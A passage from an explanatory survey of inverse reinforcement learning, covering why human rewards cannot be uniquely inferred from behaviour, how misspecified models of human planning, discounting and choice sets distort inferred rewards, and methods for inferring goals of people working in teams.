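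The tie in the third step is less exact than it sounds. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of code, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the pair without them is about 1,000 times as probable. But the theorem doesn't show that the pair without them is the true one. This difference also doesn't help against the habit planner, which could be shorter than the true pair by far more than ten bits if the fourth step is right.

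Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a planner that maximises immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that including computing time in the complexity measure does not solve this.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable attempt to reach one.

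A fairly modest assumption rules out the possibility that the person loves wet floors. One example is an upper bound on the demonstrator's shortfall, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues used in 2026. Under the reversed reward, B scores 3 and C scores 5, so someone who takes B falls short by 2. Assuming that the person never falls short by more than 1 rules out the reversed reward. The zero reward still satisfies the bound, so the learner also has to assume that the person cares about something.

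Evidence from inside the person's head would help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases, but if we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. We would still have to know what each part of the procedure referred to, which is hard to work out in a human brain.

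Asking people what they want is easier than inferring it from their actions, but speech is also behaviour. The answer "I dislike wet floors" is evidence of that preference only if we assume that people mostly try to tell the truth and mostly know what they want.

The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement leads someone to buy a product, a learner that assumes people are always rational will infer that the person wants it. A learner whose planner allows advertisements to distort choices can explain the same purchase by inferring that the person's wants stayed the same and the advertisement overrode them.

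### Learning the errors from data

A designer who doesn't know which mistakes people make might try to learn the planner with a neural network. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, with three assumptions chosen to avoid the impossibility result. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough on its own, because someone who picks the worst option in every task also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

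Each assumption led to an algorithm. When some rewards are known, the network first uses them to learn how the person turns rewards into actions. The learner then freezes the network and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network's output matches the person's behaviour. When no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly. Training then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator's behaviour, so the search starts near perfect planning and can move away from it.

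The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The researchers scored each method by computing the best plan for the inferred reward and measuring how much true reward that plan earned.

| Treatment of the planner | Average share of the possible reward |
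|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without the near-optimal start, training could produce almost any pair of network and rewards that fitted the behaviour. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grids with the walls moved, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. Accurate predictions, even in changed surroundings, are therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right goal.

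Learning the planner reduced performance because the network planned only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learned planners earned 86.9% and 88.5%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning, since the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators. It did very well with most demonstrators who made no random errors, but earned only 8.7% with one who was rational except for random errors.

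### Which errors the standard models tolerate

If every model of human behaviour is partly wrong, it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a precise question. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and g the process that really produces the person's behaviour. If the true reward is R\*, the learner sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

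f(R′) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is close enough to R\*. The definition also requires that f gives a good answer when f is correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under f.

"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards agree on which policies are best or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The three standard models differ a good deal in what misspecification they tolerate.

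| Assumed model | Finds the best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple rule | Only α is wrong |

The first row assumes, as before, that the person uses every option tied for best.

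The person who overlooks the wet patch one time in four is an example of the middle row. They take B most often, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice correctly infers that B is their best route, but it wrongly ranks A above C.

The Boltzmann model therefore handles human mistakes much better than the optimal model does, as long as people usually do what is best for them. It doesn't help with a smoker who wants to quit, because he regularly acts against his own goal.

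### Small errors with large effects

These results treat a tiny disagreement between two rewards the same as a total one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a similar reward, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a similar reward is not guaranteed.

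On their scale from 0 to 1 for the distance d between two rewards, unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, and rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are 1 apart. A model f is ε-robust to g if, in addition to the earlier conditions,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂. Now let f₁ be a behavioural model with discount factor γ₁, and f₂ the same model with γ₂. Suppose that potential shaping with the matching discount factor never changes the behaviour that either predicts, which is true of all three standard models. The theorem states that in any task where actions affect what happens next,

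if γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f₁ is not ε-robust to f₂ for any ε < 0.5

If the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, it is not guaranteed to find a reward much better than an unrelated one.

We can see why by splitting routes A and B into two legs again. The first leg takes one minute on both routes. The second takes two minutes on B and one minute on A, but on A it crosses a wet patch. Each minute has a reward of −1 and the patch has a penalty of p, so B is better than A by γ(p − 1). The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and takes B 3.5 times as often as A. Setting 0.9(p − 1) equal to log 3.5 gives p = 2.39.

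Now suppose the person also receives a bonus of 90 on reaching the landing on route B and a penalty of 100 on leaving it. Since 90 − 0.9×100 = 0, their behaviour does not change. If the learner is given both amounts but assumes γ is 0.91, it calculates 90 − 0.91×100 = −1. It therefore undervalues route B, and must infer a larger penalty for the wet patch on A to explain why the person often takes B.

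| Bonus and later penalty | Estimate of p with γ = 0.89 | With γ = 0.90 (correct) | With γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| 90 and 100 | 1.28 | 2.39 | 3.48 |
| 9,000 and 10,000 | −110 | 2.39 | 112 |

In the bottom row, an error of 0.01 in γ makes the person seem terrified of wet floors if it goes in one direction and seem to love them if it goes in the other. A machine that used the second estimate elsewhere would go out of its way to cross wet floors. The error in γ multiplies the later penalty, so even a tiny error can have an arbitrarily large effect if the penalty is large enough. In the top row, where the reward consists only of minutes and wet patches, the same error hardly matters.

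Skalse and Abate proved a corresponding theorem for the transition probabilities, with the same limit of 0.5. They illustrate it with a person on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for each of these three moves, and another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moves to the left are the exact opposites, both people head right. But the second person would head left if the floor were not slippery, so a learner that doesn't know it is slippery could infer the opposite of what this person wants.

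The third result concerns small errors in the observed policy, and covers every model in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models. Suppose someone barely cares about the routes, with weights of −0.01 per minute and −0.02 per wet patch. With β = 1, they take A on 33.3% of trips, B on 33.7% and C on 33.0%. Someone with the opposite weights takes B on 33.0% and C on 33.7%. An error of less than one percentage point in these frequencies is enough to confuse the two people.

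Excluding very small rewards does not solve this, because adding 7 to every route's score makes the reward large without changing the behaviour. The theorem applies whenever the possible rewards include all those of some fixed overall size. A designer could avoid this result by assuming that the person cares at least a minimum amount about the differences between routes.

### When a better model gives a better reward

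Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also began with a worst case. When actions can take any value in a range, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. This person is almost identical to the model by the usual measures, but the inferred reward can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the differences would have to coincide with the recorded actions.

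Their main theorem limits the error under two conditions. Write θ\* for the true reward weights and θ′ for the inferred ones. Then

average of ‖θ′ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The left side is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, averaged over possible recordings. The KL divergence measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's, and is zero when they are identical. As the model of the person improves, the limit on the error in the reward shrinks in proportion.

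One condition is that a single reward fits the recordings best. The other is strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. As a weight increases, the logarithm of each action's probability may rise and then fall, but it must curve downwards throughout. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that once an action becomes less attractive as the weight increases, it should not become attractive again. They also found a simple navigation task that breaks this rule. Going up is the best move in that task when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

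The person who overlooks the wet patch also breaks the theorem's condition, so the theorem does not cover them. With the weight per minute fitted earlier, raising the penalty for a patch from 2 to 4 lowers their use of route A from 35% to 21%. Raising it from 4 to 6 lowers their use only to 18%, because they take A on 17.5% of trips without noticing the patch. The logarithm of their probability of taking A therefore flattens out instead of falling faster as the penalty rises.

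For a wrong discount factor, the KL divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With three routes, rewards of at most 5, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this comes to 33. The divergence between the person with the cups and someone who picks routes at random is only 0.30, so the limit is too loose to be much use here. It also grows with the largest reward, which is consistent with the enormous errors in the bottom row of the table above.

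Skalse and Abate object to both conditions, because several rewards fit equally well in most real tasks and Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between weights. The two nearly indifferent people above have almost the same weights but want opposite things. Doubling all of a person's weights moves the weights far from their original values without changing any of that person's preferences.

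Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their theorem for what happens in practice. In three grid tasks, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every experiment, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

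They then collected landing attempts from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate these players and gradually moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred reward improved as the model moved closer to the imitation, with no sudden failures. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, so it could not infer large rewards that cancel out, as on the landing of route B.

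### Options the person did not consider

A learner can have the right model of how a person plans and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

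The same mistake can reverse both preferences inferred for the person with the cups. Suppose a newcomer doesn't know about route B. They dislike extra minutes and wet patches exactly as much as the fitted weights suggest, so they take A twice as often as C, six times to three over nine trips. A colleague then shows them route B, and they take it on the tenth trip.

A learner may assume that the person knew all three routes from the start. The person took C three times as often as B, although C is two minutes longer, so this learner gives each minute a reward of half of log 3, or +0.55. To explain why the person took the short route A even more often, it gives the wet patch a reward of +2.34. These weights exactly reproduce how often the person took each route over the ten trips, but they imply that the person likes longer walks and wet floors.

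Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids containing lava to test what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. They compared the robot's results with those it would have achieved if it had known the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan, but some losses were very large. The largest came when the person's best option was missing from their real options, and the person's options and the robot's list each included some that the other lacked. In extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

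In one test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, a plausible habit for someone who takes "goal" to mean the place to finish. The only such path available was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed the person could have avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere, so it became much too tolerant of lava.

Freedman and colleagues proved that errors of this kind cause zero expected loss if the person would make the same choice from either list and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. The mistake makes the robot too confident in one direction and too cautious in the other, so the effects cancel out.

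### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Skalse and Abate's theorems show that inference isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it usually fails. A single pair of rewards is enough to violate their definition of robustness, and they point out that a learner could fail this test and still come close to the truth for most rewards. The failure in the discount example came from a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000 that happened to cancel out, and few people have such strong preferences about a landing.

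They suggest replacing the worst case with a probability. Suppose a designer can name a set of plausible rewards that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ, and the learner chooses from the same set. If the model is ε-robust within that set, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer then has to justify the set, because the error bound doesn't apply if the true reward is left out.

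Learning can fail even without extreme rewards. In Shah and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed optimal choices earned only 8.5% of the possible reward when the demonstrator was rational apart from random errors. Chan and colleagues' biased demonstrators also misled learners that modelled them wrongly. Because these demonstrators were simulated, the results do not show how often real people would cause such failures, though random errors and short-sightedness are not unusual in people.

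The kind of error therefore matters at least as much as its size. A designer who is confident that the person with the cups cares only about minutes and wet patches can safely be wrong about β, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would have little effect. The same confidence would not help with the newcomer, whose ten trips suggest the opposite of their real preferences about both minutes and wet patches.

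## Inferring the goals of people who work in a team

The learner misjudged the newcomer with the cups because it had the wrong set of options for that person. Teammates complicate inference in a similar way, because each person's actions change what is worth doing for the others. Someone in a team may be acting on their own wishes, responding to a teammate, or acting on a guess about what the teammate wants, and all three can look the same on camera.

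Suppose Ana and Ben do the dishes together every evening, and Ana picks a job first. Ben may like drying, in which case he dries on 90% of evenings whatever Ana does. Or he may have no favourite and take whichever job is free on 90% of evenings. The learner starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50%. If it sees Ben dry while Ana washes, it learns nothing about which explanation is right, because both give this a probability of 90%. When Ana dries, Ben has a 10% probability of washing if he likes drying and a 90% probability if he takes the free job. Seeing him wash therefore raises the probability that he takes the free job to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

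Ana's choice to dry is informative because, like the locked door on route B, it changes Ben's situation. But if she washes every evening, even a year of recordings will support the two explanations equally. A practised team with fixed habits may therefore reveal less about what its members want than a team that is still working out who does what.

Ben may also prefer washing but leave the sink to Ana because he guesses that she likes washing. The learner also needs to observe evenings when Ben arrives first to distinguish this explanation from the others.

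| What happens | If Ben likes drying | If he fills the free job | If he leaves the sink to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana washes, then Ben dries | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ana dries, then Ben washes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ben arrives first and dries | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely. After one evening like the second row and one like the third, the probability is 7% that Ben likes drying, 33% that he fills the free job and 60% that he leaves the sink to Ana. In the last explanation, now the most probable, Ben wants to wash, although he dried when he had a free choice.

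### When the best choice depends on someone else

A learner that ignores a teammate can also misjudge how strong a preference is. Suppose two people carry cups at the same time, and each delays the other by 2 minutes if they use the same route. One always uses A, which takes 2 minutes, and the other always uses B, which takes 3. A learner that studies the first person alone, and assumes optimal choice, concludes that they would accept at most 1 extra minute to avoid a wet patch. But with a colleague on B, that route would take the first person 5 minutes, the same as C, so they might accept up to 3 extra minutes to avoid the patch.

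To allow for this, a learner needs an assumption about how the two people's choices are related. A common one is that they have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If both people count a wet patch as 2 minutes, the two-person problem has three equilibria: the first person takes A and the second takes B, the first takes B and the second takes A, or each independently takes B with probability 3/4 and A with probability 1/4. Knowing both people's rewards exactly would not be enough to predict which equilibrium to expect.

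Several rewards can fit one person's behaviour. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) identify an extra difficulty with teams, which is that several patterns of joint behaviour can fit one set of rewards.

In their survey, Arora and Doshi use "ambiguity" to mean that many rewards fit the same record of behaviour. They also describe methods for demonstrators who interact. In one, by Bogert and Doshi, a robot must cross hallways patrolled by two other robots and reach a goal without being detected, though it can see only parts of their rounds. It infers a reward for each patroller from the parts it sees and works out the policy that each reward implies. It then uses these policies to estimate where each patroller could be at every future moment, and plans a path that avoids them.

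The patrollers rarely meet, so the method models their movements separately and treats only their encounters as a game. It assumes that they play one of the game's Nash equilibria, but which one is unknown to the learner. Modelling movements separately saves a great deal of computation, because five patrollers with 100 possible positions each have 10 billion joint arrangements but only 500 individual positions.

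Bogert and Doshi also considered a learner that does not know how reliably the patrollers move. They split each movement into parts, such as turning the left wheel and turning the right wheel. If each wheel turns correctly 95% of the time, independently of the other, the patroller moves forward as intended about 90% of the time. Because other movements use the same wheels, the learner can estimate the reliability of movements it has never seen.

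Arora and Doshi also describe methods that model all the demonstrators jointly. Reddy and colleagues used a general-sum game, in which each participant has a separate reward and interests may partly agree and partly conflict. Lin and colleagues used Bayesian inference for a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The zero-sum assumption removes some of the ambiguity, since one player's reward determines the other's, but it would be a poor fit for Ana and Ben because they work as a team.

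Exact equilibrium, like optimal choice, is a strict assumption because people make mistakes. A weaker assumption is that each person is Boltzmann-rational given how the others usually behave. Suppose that washing or drying is worth 2 to Ben when Ana does the other job, and 0 when they both do the same one. If they choose at the same time and Ana washes three evenings in four, drying is worth 1.5 to him on average and washing is worth 0.5. With β = 1, he dries 73% of the time.

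*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAMQL, a method based on this assumption. For each agent, MAMQL learns a soft Q function that averages over what the others do, using the same approach as inverse soft-Q learning for one person. It then looks for a reward whose averages over the others' actions fit that Q function. But a Ben who gets 1.5 from drying and 0.5 from washing, whatever Ana does, has the same averages as the Ben who wants to avoid crowding, so the method needs an additional preference for some rewards over others to choose between them.

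In one of their tests, two agents collected gems. An agent scored 1 for a gem of its own colour. A purple gem was worth 6, but the agents could collect one only when both were standing on purple gems. Agents trained by MAMQL pursued the purple gems and picked up their own colour on the way, scoring 13.05 each on average against the demonstrators' 14.42. The best rival method, whose agents pursued only purple gems, scored 11.45. At a simulated crossroads with four cars, MAMQL almost matched the demonstrators, but in a cooperative cooking game it scored 13.23 against their 24.3. The demonstrators were all trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases the Boltzmann assumption can't capture.

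### Teammates who see different things

If everyone on a team wants the same result, the learner has only one reward to find, but it still has to account for what each person could see. In *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) studied a team version of the earlier onion-sorting task, with two people on opposite sides of the conveyor. If both reach for the conveyor at once, to take an onion or return a good one, they get in each other's way. Whether someone is about to reach depends partly on whether they have found a blemish, which the person opposite may not be able to see.

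Earlier methods let every agent's policy depend on the full state of the task, including the other agent's private information. A robot that learns such a policy has to guess this information when it works with a person. Suppose the two are sorting onions, and the robot wrongly judges the person's onion to be blemished. It expects the person to use the bin, so it puts its own onion on the conveyor and runs into the person's hand.

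Sengadu Suresh and colleagues instead used a decentralised Markov decision process, in which the agents share one reward but each acts only on its own part of the state, and the parts together make up the whole. They combined this with adversarial IRL. The discriminator now compares joint recordings of both agents with recordings of the demonstrating team. The shared reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is again the discriminator's probability that the behaviour came from the demonstrators. Each agent improves its own policy under that reward. During training, a separate network with access to the full state helps to judge the agents' progress, but each policy receives only what its agent could observe.

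At the end, the robot takes over the policy of the person it replaces. It no longer needs the network that sees everything.

Unlike the original AIRL, this method lets the reward depend on actions as well as states. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues chose this because separating the reward from potential shaping requires strong assumptions. Their reward therefore lacks AIRL's guarantee that it will still work when the environment changes.

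They first tested the method in a simulation where a robot arm feeds a patient who moves towards the spoon. A trained program supplied the demonstrations for both the robot and the patient. During testing, they added a small error to the robot's information about the patient, to imitate a real camera. They compared the method with MA-AIRL, a multi-agent version of AIRL that assumes a noisy equilibrium, and Co-GAIL, a relative of GAIL for teams. The table shows averages over 100 attempts.

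| | Steps to finish | Unwanted contacts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

In the onion-sorting task, four teams of two human demonstrators each sorted ten batches of ten imitation onions while two cameras recorded them, giving about 25,000 pairs of joint states and actions. Over 2,304 states of the task, the best Co-GAIL policy led to 153 clashes over the conveyor, the best MA-AIRL policy led to 96, and Dec-AIRL led to 27.

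The researchers then had a physical robot sort five batches of ten onions with lab members who had not worked on the paper. These partners followed a fixed routine, so the test shows little about how the robot would cope with someone who adapts to it. With Dec-AIRL, the robot and its partner binned 75% of the blemished onions, compared with 60% with MA-AIRL and 100% for two people. The difference between the two methods is small. In the rounded averages for each batch, both robots' teams binned three blemished onions and two good ones, but the Dec-AIRL team left one blemished onion on the table and the MA-AIRL team left two. The fall from 96 clashes to 27 is stronger evidence that it helps to model what each worker can see.

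### When people join, leave or change

Dec-AIRL assumes that the same people stay for the whole task. On a factory floor, someone may come over to hold a table leg while a colleague screws it in, then return to other work. If the learner doesn't account for the helper leaving, it may infer that the colleague stops before the next leg because they dislike the job, when they stop because attaching a leg takes two people.

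Sengadu Suresh (2024), in *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to such open teams. The recordings now include who is on the team at each step, and the model includes the chance that an action brings someone in or lets them leave. The shared reward can depend on the current team as well as on states and actions, so it can balance the benefit of a helper against the time that person spends helping.

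In a simulation, agents on a grid of nine squares put out a small, a medium and a large fire, and could call for help. With up to three agents, the open method kept them active for 12.4, 9.3 and 8.3 steps on average, while the closed version kept all three active for 10.3 steps. The open team took longer to finish but did slightly less work in total (29.9 agent-steps against 31.0) and earned a higher reward (37.9 against 35.7). The demonstrations were also simulated, though their designer based them on human preferences.

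A teammate's way of working may also change during a task, for example when they get tired and help less. Sengadu Suresh developed another version that learns a separate reward for each type of teammate and allows the type to change during the task. In the dishes example, one type might prefer drying and the other might take whichever job is free. If Ben switches from one type to the other when he gets tired, a single reward fitted to all his evenings would not describe either type accurately.

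### Teammates who are still working each other out

Assuming a shared reward does not help when people have different priorities and have only just met. Equilibrium methods usually assume that everyone knows everyone else's reward from the start. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and modelled what each person might have concluded about the others so far. Their method, MIRL-ToM, is named after theory of mind, the psychological term for this kind of reasoning.

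The designer first writes a list of profiles, which are rewards that a teammate might have. The method then works in two phases. In the first, it goes through the recordings and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each profile would have seemed at every step to someone watching that teammate. In the second, it fits a reward to each person separately with maximum entropy IRL. To predict what a person would do under a candidate reward, it simulates their teammates using the probabilities estimated in the first phase.

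To see why the timing matters, suppose Ben is working with Ana for the first time. He thinks it equally likely that she likes washing, in which case she washes 90% of the time, or that she doesn't care, in which case she washes half the time. After she washes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the probability that she likes washing is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or 85%. If Ben arrives first on Thursday and dries, he may be leaving the sink to her. If he had done the same on Monday, before seeing her wash, consideration for Ana would have been a weaker explanation, and his choice would have been better evidence that he likes drying.

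Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-member search-and-rescue team. The medic can search for victims, treat them and call for help. The explorer is rewarded for searching, answering calls and evacuating victims, but can't treat anyone. Both must be in the same place to evacuate a victim. The researchers chose the true rewards, generated 16 recordings of 25 steps each and checked how well the method recovered the rewards under different assumptions about the teammate. The table shows the explorer's reward weights.

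| | True reward | Teammate's reward known | Profiles include the true reward | Profiles leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting close to a call for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Difference from recorded behaviour | 2.25 | 3.06 | 2.13 | 1.26 |

The last row sums the differences between the amounts of each feature that the recorded and learned agents collected. Even the true reward scores 2.25, because the simulated agents choose partly at random. An explorer with the opposite goals scores 14.84. All three learned rewards therefore lead to behaviour close to the explorer's, but they differ on what the explorer wants most. Knowing the medic's reward perfectly was not enough to identify the explorer's main goal.

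The method overestimated the medic's weight for waiting, giving it between 0.23 and 0.27 when the true weight was only 0.03. The medic often has to wait for the explorer to arrive, so the method probably treated part of this response to a teammate as a preference for waiting. It did so even when it was given the teammate's true reward.

The list of profiles also has to be reasonable. When the researchers made the learner assume that each agent believed the other had the opposite goals, the estimated weights never converged. This makes sense, because agents with the opposite goals evacuated nobody in the simulations, and without a partner's help, no weight on evacuating can reproduce the evacuations in the recordings.

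In a final test, the two demonstrating agents did not know each other's rewards and updated their beliefs as they worked. The method again produced behaviour close to theirs, with differences of 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer. However, the same software simulated both the agents' reasoning about each other and the learner's model of that reasoning. Real teammates may form their beliefs differently. Wu and colleagues describe tests with people as the next step.

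A machine that joins a team has to infer its teammates' goals while it works. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents that must help unfamiliar partners without knowing their reward, much as in the assistance games discussed later. The system first builds a library of how simulated partners behave under many known rewards, and trains helpers whose actions depend on the partner's reward. When it meets a new partner, it assigns higher probability to rewards whose stored examples resemble what the partner is doing. Suppose the library contains equal numbers of cautious and aggressive players. If a partner's moves match three times as many cautious examples as aggressive ones, caution gets a probability of about 75%.

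The helpers then act on the average reward, not the most probable one, and need no further training. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft, the researchers paired them with 11 kinds of simulated partner, using a scale on which the best helper for each kind scored 100. The method averaged about 99, compared with 89 for a helper that always played aggressively. When partners in another game changed their goals, the helpers adjusted within five to ten rounds. But the designers had chosen the components of these partners' rewards, such as caution and aggression, and the helpers had practised with mixtures of the same components, so a partner who wanted something else would have no good match in the library.

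### Teams that divide the work differently

Recordings of several teams raise another problem, because each team may divide the work differently. Suppose that in half the recorded pairs the taller person always washes and the shorter person dries, and in the other half they do the reverse. A method that learns separate policies for taller and shorter people will produce two policies that each wash half the time. Two robots that follow these policies independently will both wash or both dry on half of all evenings, which none of the recorded pairs did.

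Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, addressed this mixture with a method called DTIL, which copies behaviour and also models what each person was trying to do at each moment. Each team member has a two-level policy. The upper level chooses a subtask, such as working at the left conveyor belt, based on the person's current subtask and what they can see. The lower level chooses the actions that carry it out. Two workers following learned policies can still start at the same belt, as people do, but one can switch after seeing the other there.

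The cameras record actions but not subtasks, so DTIL uses the expectation-maximisation approach that other researchers used to fill in missing steps:

1. Using the current policies, find the most probable sequence of subtasks behind each recording.
2. Let the learned team attempt the task and record what it does.
3. Adjust both levels of each policy to bring the learned behaviour closer to the demonstrations, using inverse soft-Q learning.
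4. Repeat.

Seo and Unhelkar proved that a person's two-level policy can be recovered from how often each combination of observation, action, current subtask and previous subtask occurs, if the task and the other members' policies are fixed. They also gave conditions under which each round improves the fit. But several sets of subtasks may explain the same recordings, and the method may find one that is only locally best. The designer can help it find the right one by labelling the subtasks in some of the recordings.

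They tested DTIL on six simulated tasks with simulated demonstrators, who worked through subtasks in four of them. The table compares DTIL's rewards on these four tasks with those of behaviour cloning and of inverse soft-Q learning applied to each agent separately, without subtasks. Higher rewards are better, so the negative rewards in the third row are better when they are closer to zero.

| Task | Demonstrators | Behaviour cloning | Separate soft-Q | DTIL | DTIL with 20% of labels |
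|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs | 24.1 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Three jobs | 28.7 | 11.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Movers | −99 | −150 | −107 | −108 | −99 |
| Flood rescue | 4.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Without labels, DTIL clearly beat the simpler soft-Q method only on the task with two jobs. In two StarCraft battles between teams of five, DTIL earned slightly more reward, but both methods won 47% of the time. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that some of the tasks were simple enough for a method without subtasks to pick out one good way of working. That would explain its high reward, but a method that learns only one way of working wouldn't help a machine understand a teammate who works in another way.

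For that purpose, it matters more whether the method can tell which subtask someone has in mind. With 20% of the labels, DTIL identified the right subtask 72% to 78% of the time on tasks with two or three subtasks, where guessing would be right 50% or 33% of the time. On Movers, an older Bayesian method was right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for DTIL. On the flood task, DTIL did better than the older method for one team member and worse for the other. The older method works only when there are few possible states, and its policies performed the Movers task as badly as behaviour cloning.

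DTIL does not require a shared reward or a calculated equilibrium, but it assumes the designer can list the possible subtasks in advance. If the list contains only washing and drying, and Ben sometimes leaves the kitchen to give Ana time alone, the learner has to classify his leaving as a strange way of washing or drying.

Recording real teams is also more work than recording one person. *R2BC*, a procedure used in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lets one person demonstrate for a whole team by controlling its members in turn. In one test, two simulated agents had to guide a ball without touching the walls while each pulled on it. A researcher steered one agent with a game controller while a learned policy ran the other, then switched agents. The policies trained on the new data between rounds, so the person's partner gradually improved.

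The learning methods ranked in the same order with these human demonstrations as with artificial ones. This is encouraging, but the demonstrations came from one person, who helped design the experiment. A person who plays every part also knows what the whole team is meant to achieve. Such recordings can show how to respond to a clumsy partner, but not how people act when they are unsure what a teammate wants.

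### What teammates tell each other

People on a team can reduce that uncertainty by talking. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how quickly an observer can infer a team's goal from what its members do and say. In their simulated mazes, a human character wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors. The character may begin with an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" In one maze, the character could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem was closer to a red door. The instruction therefore suggested that the character wanted the yellow or blue gem before anyone had moved.

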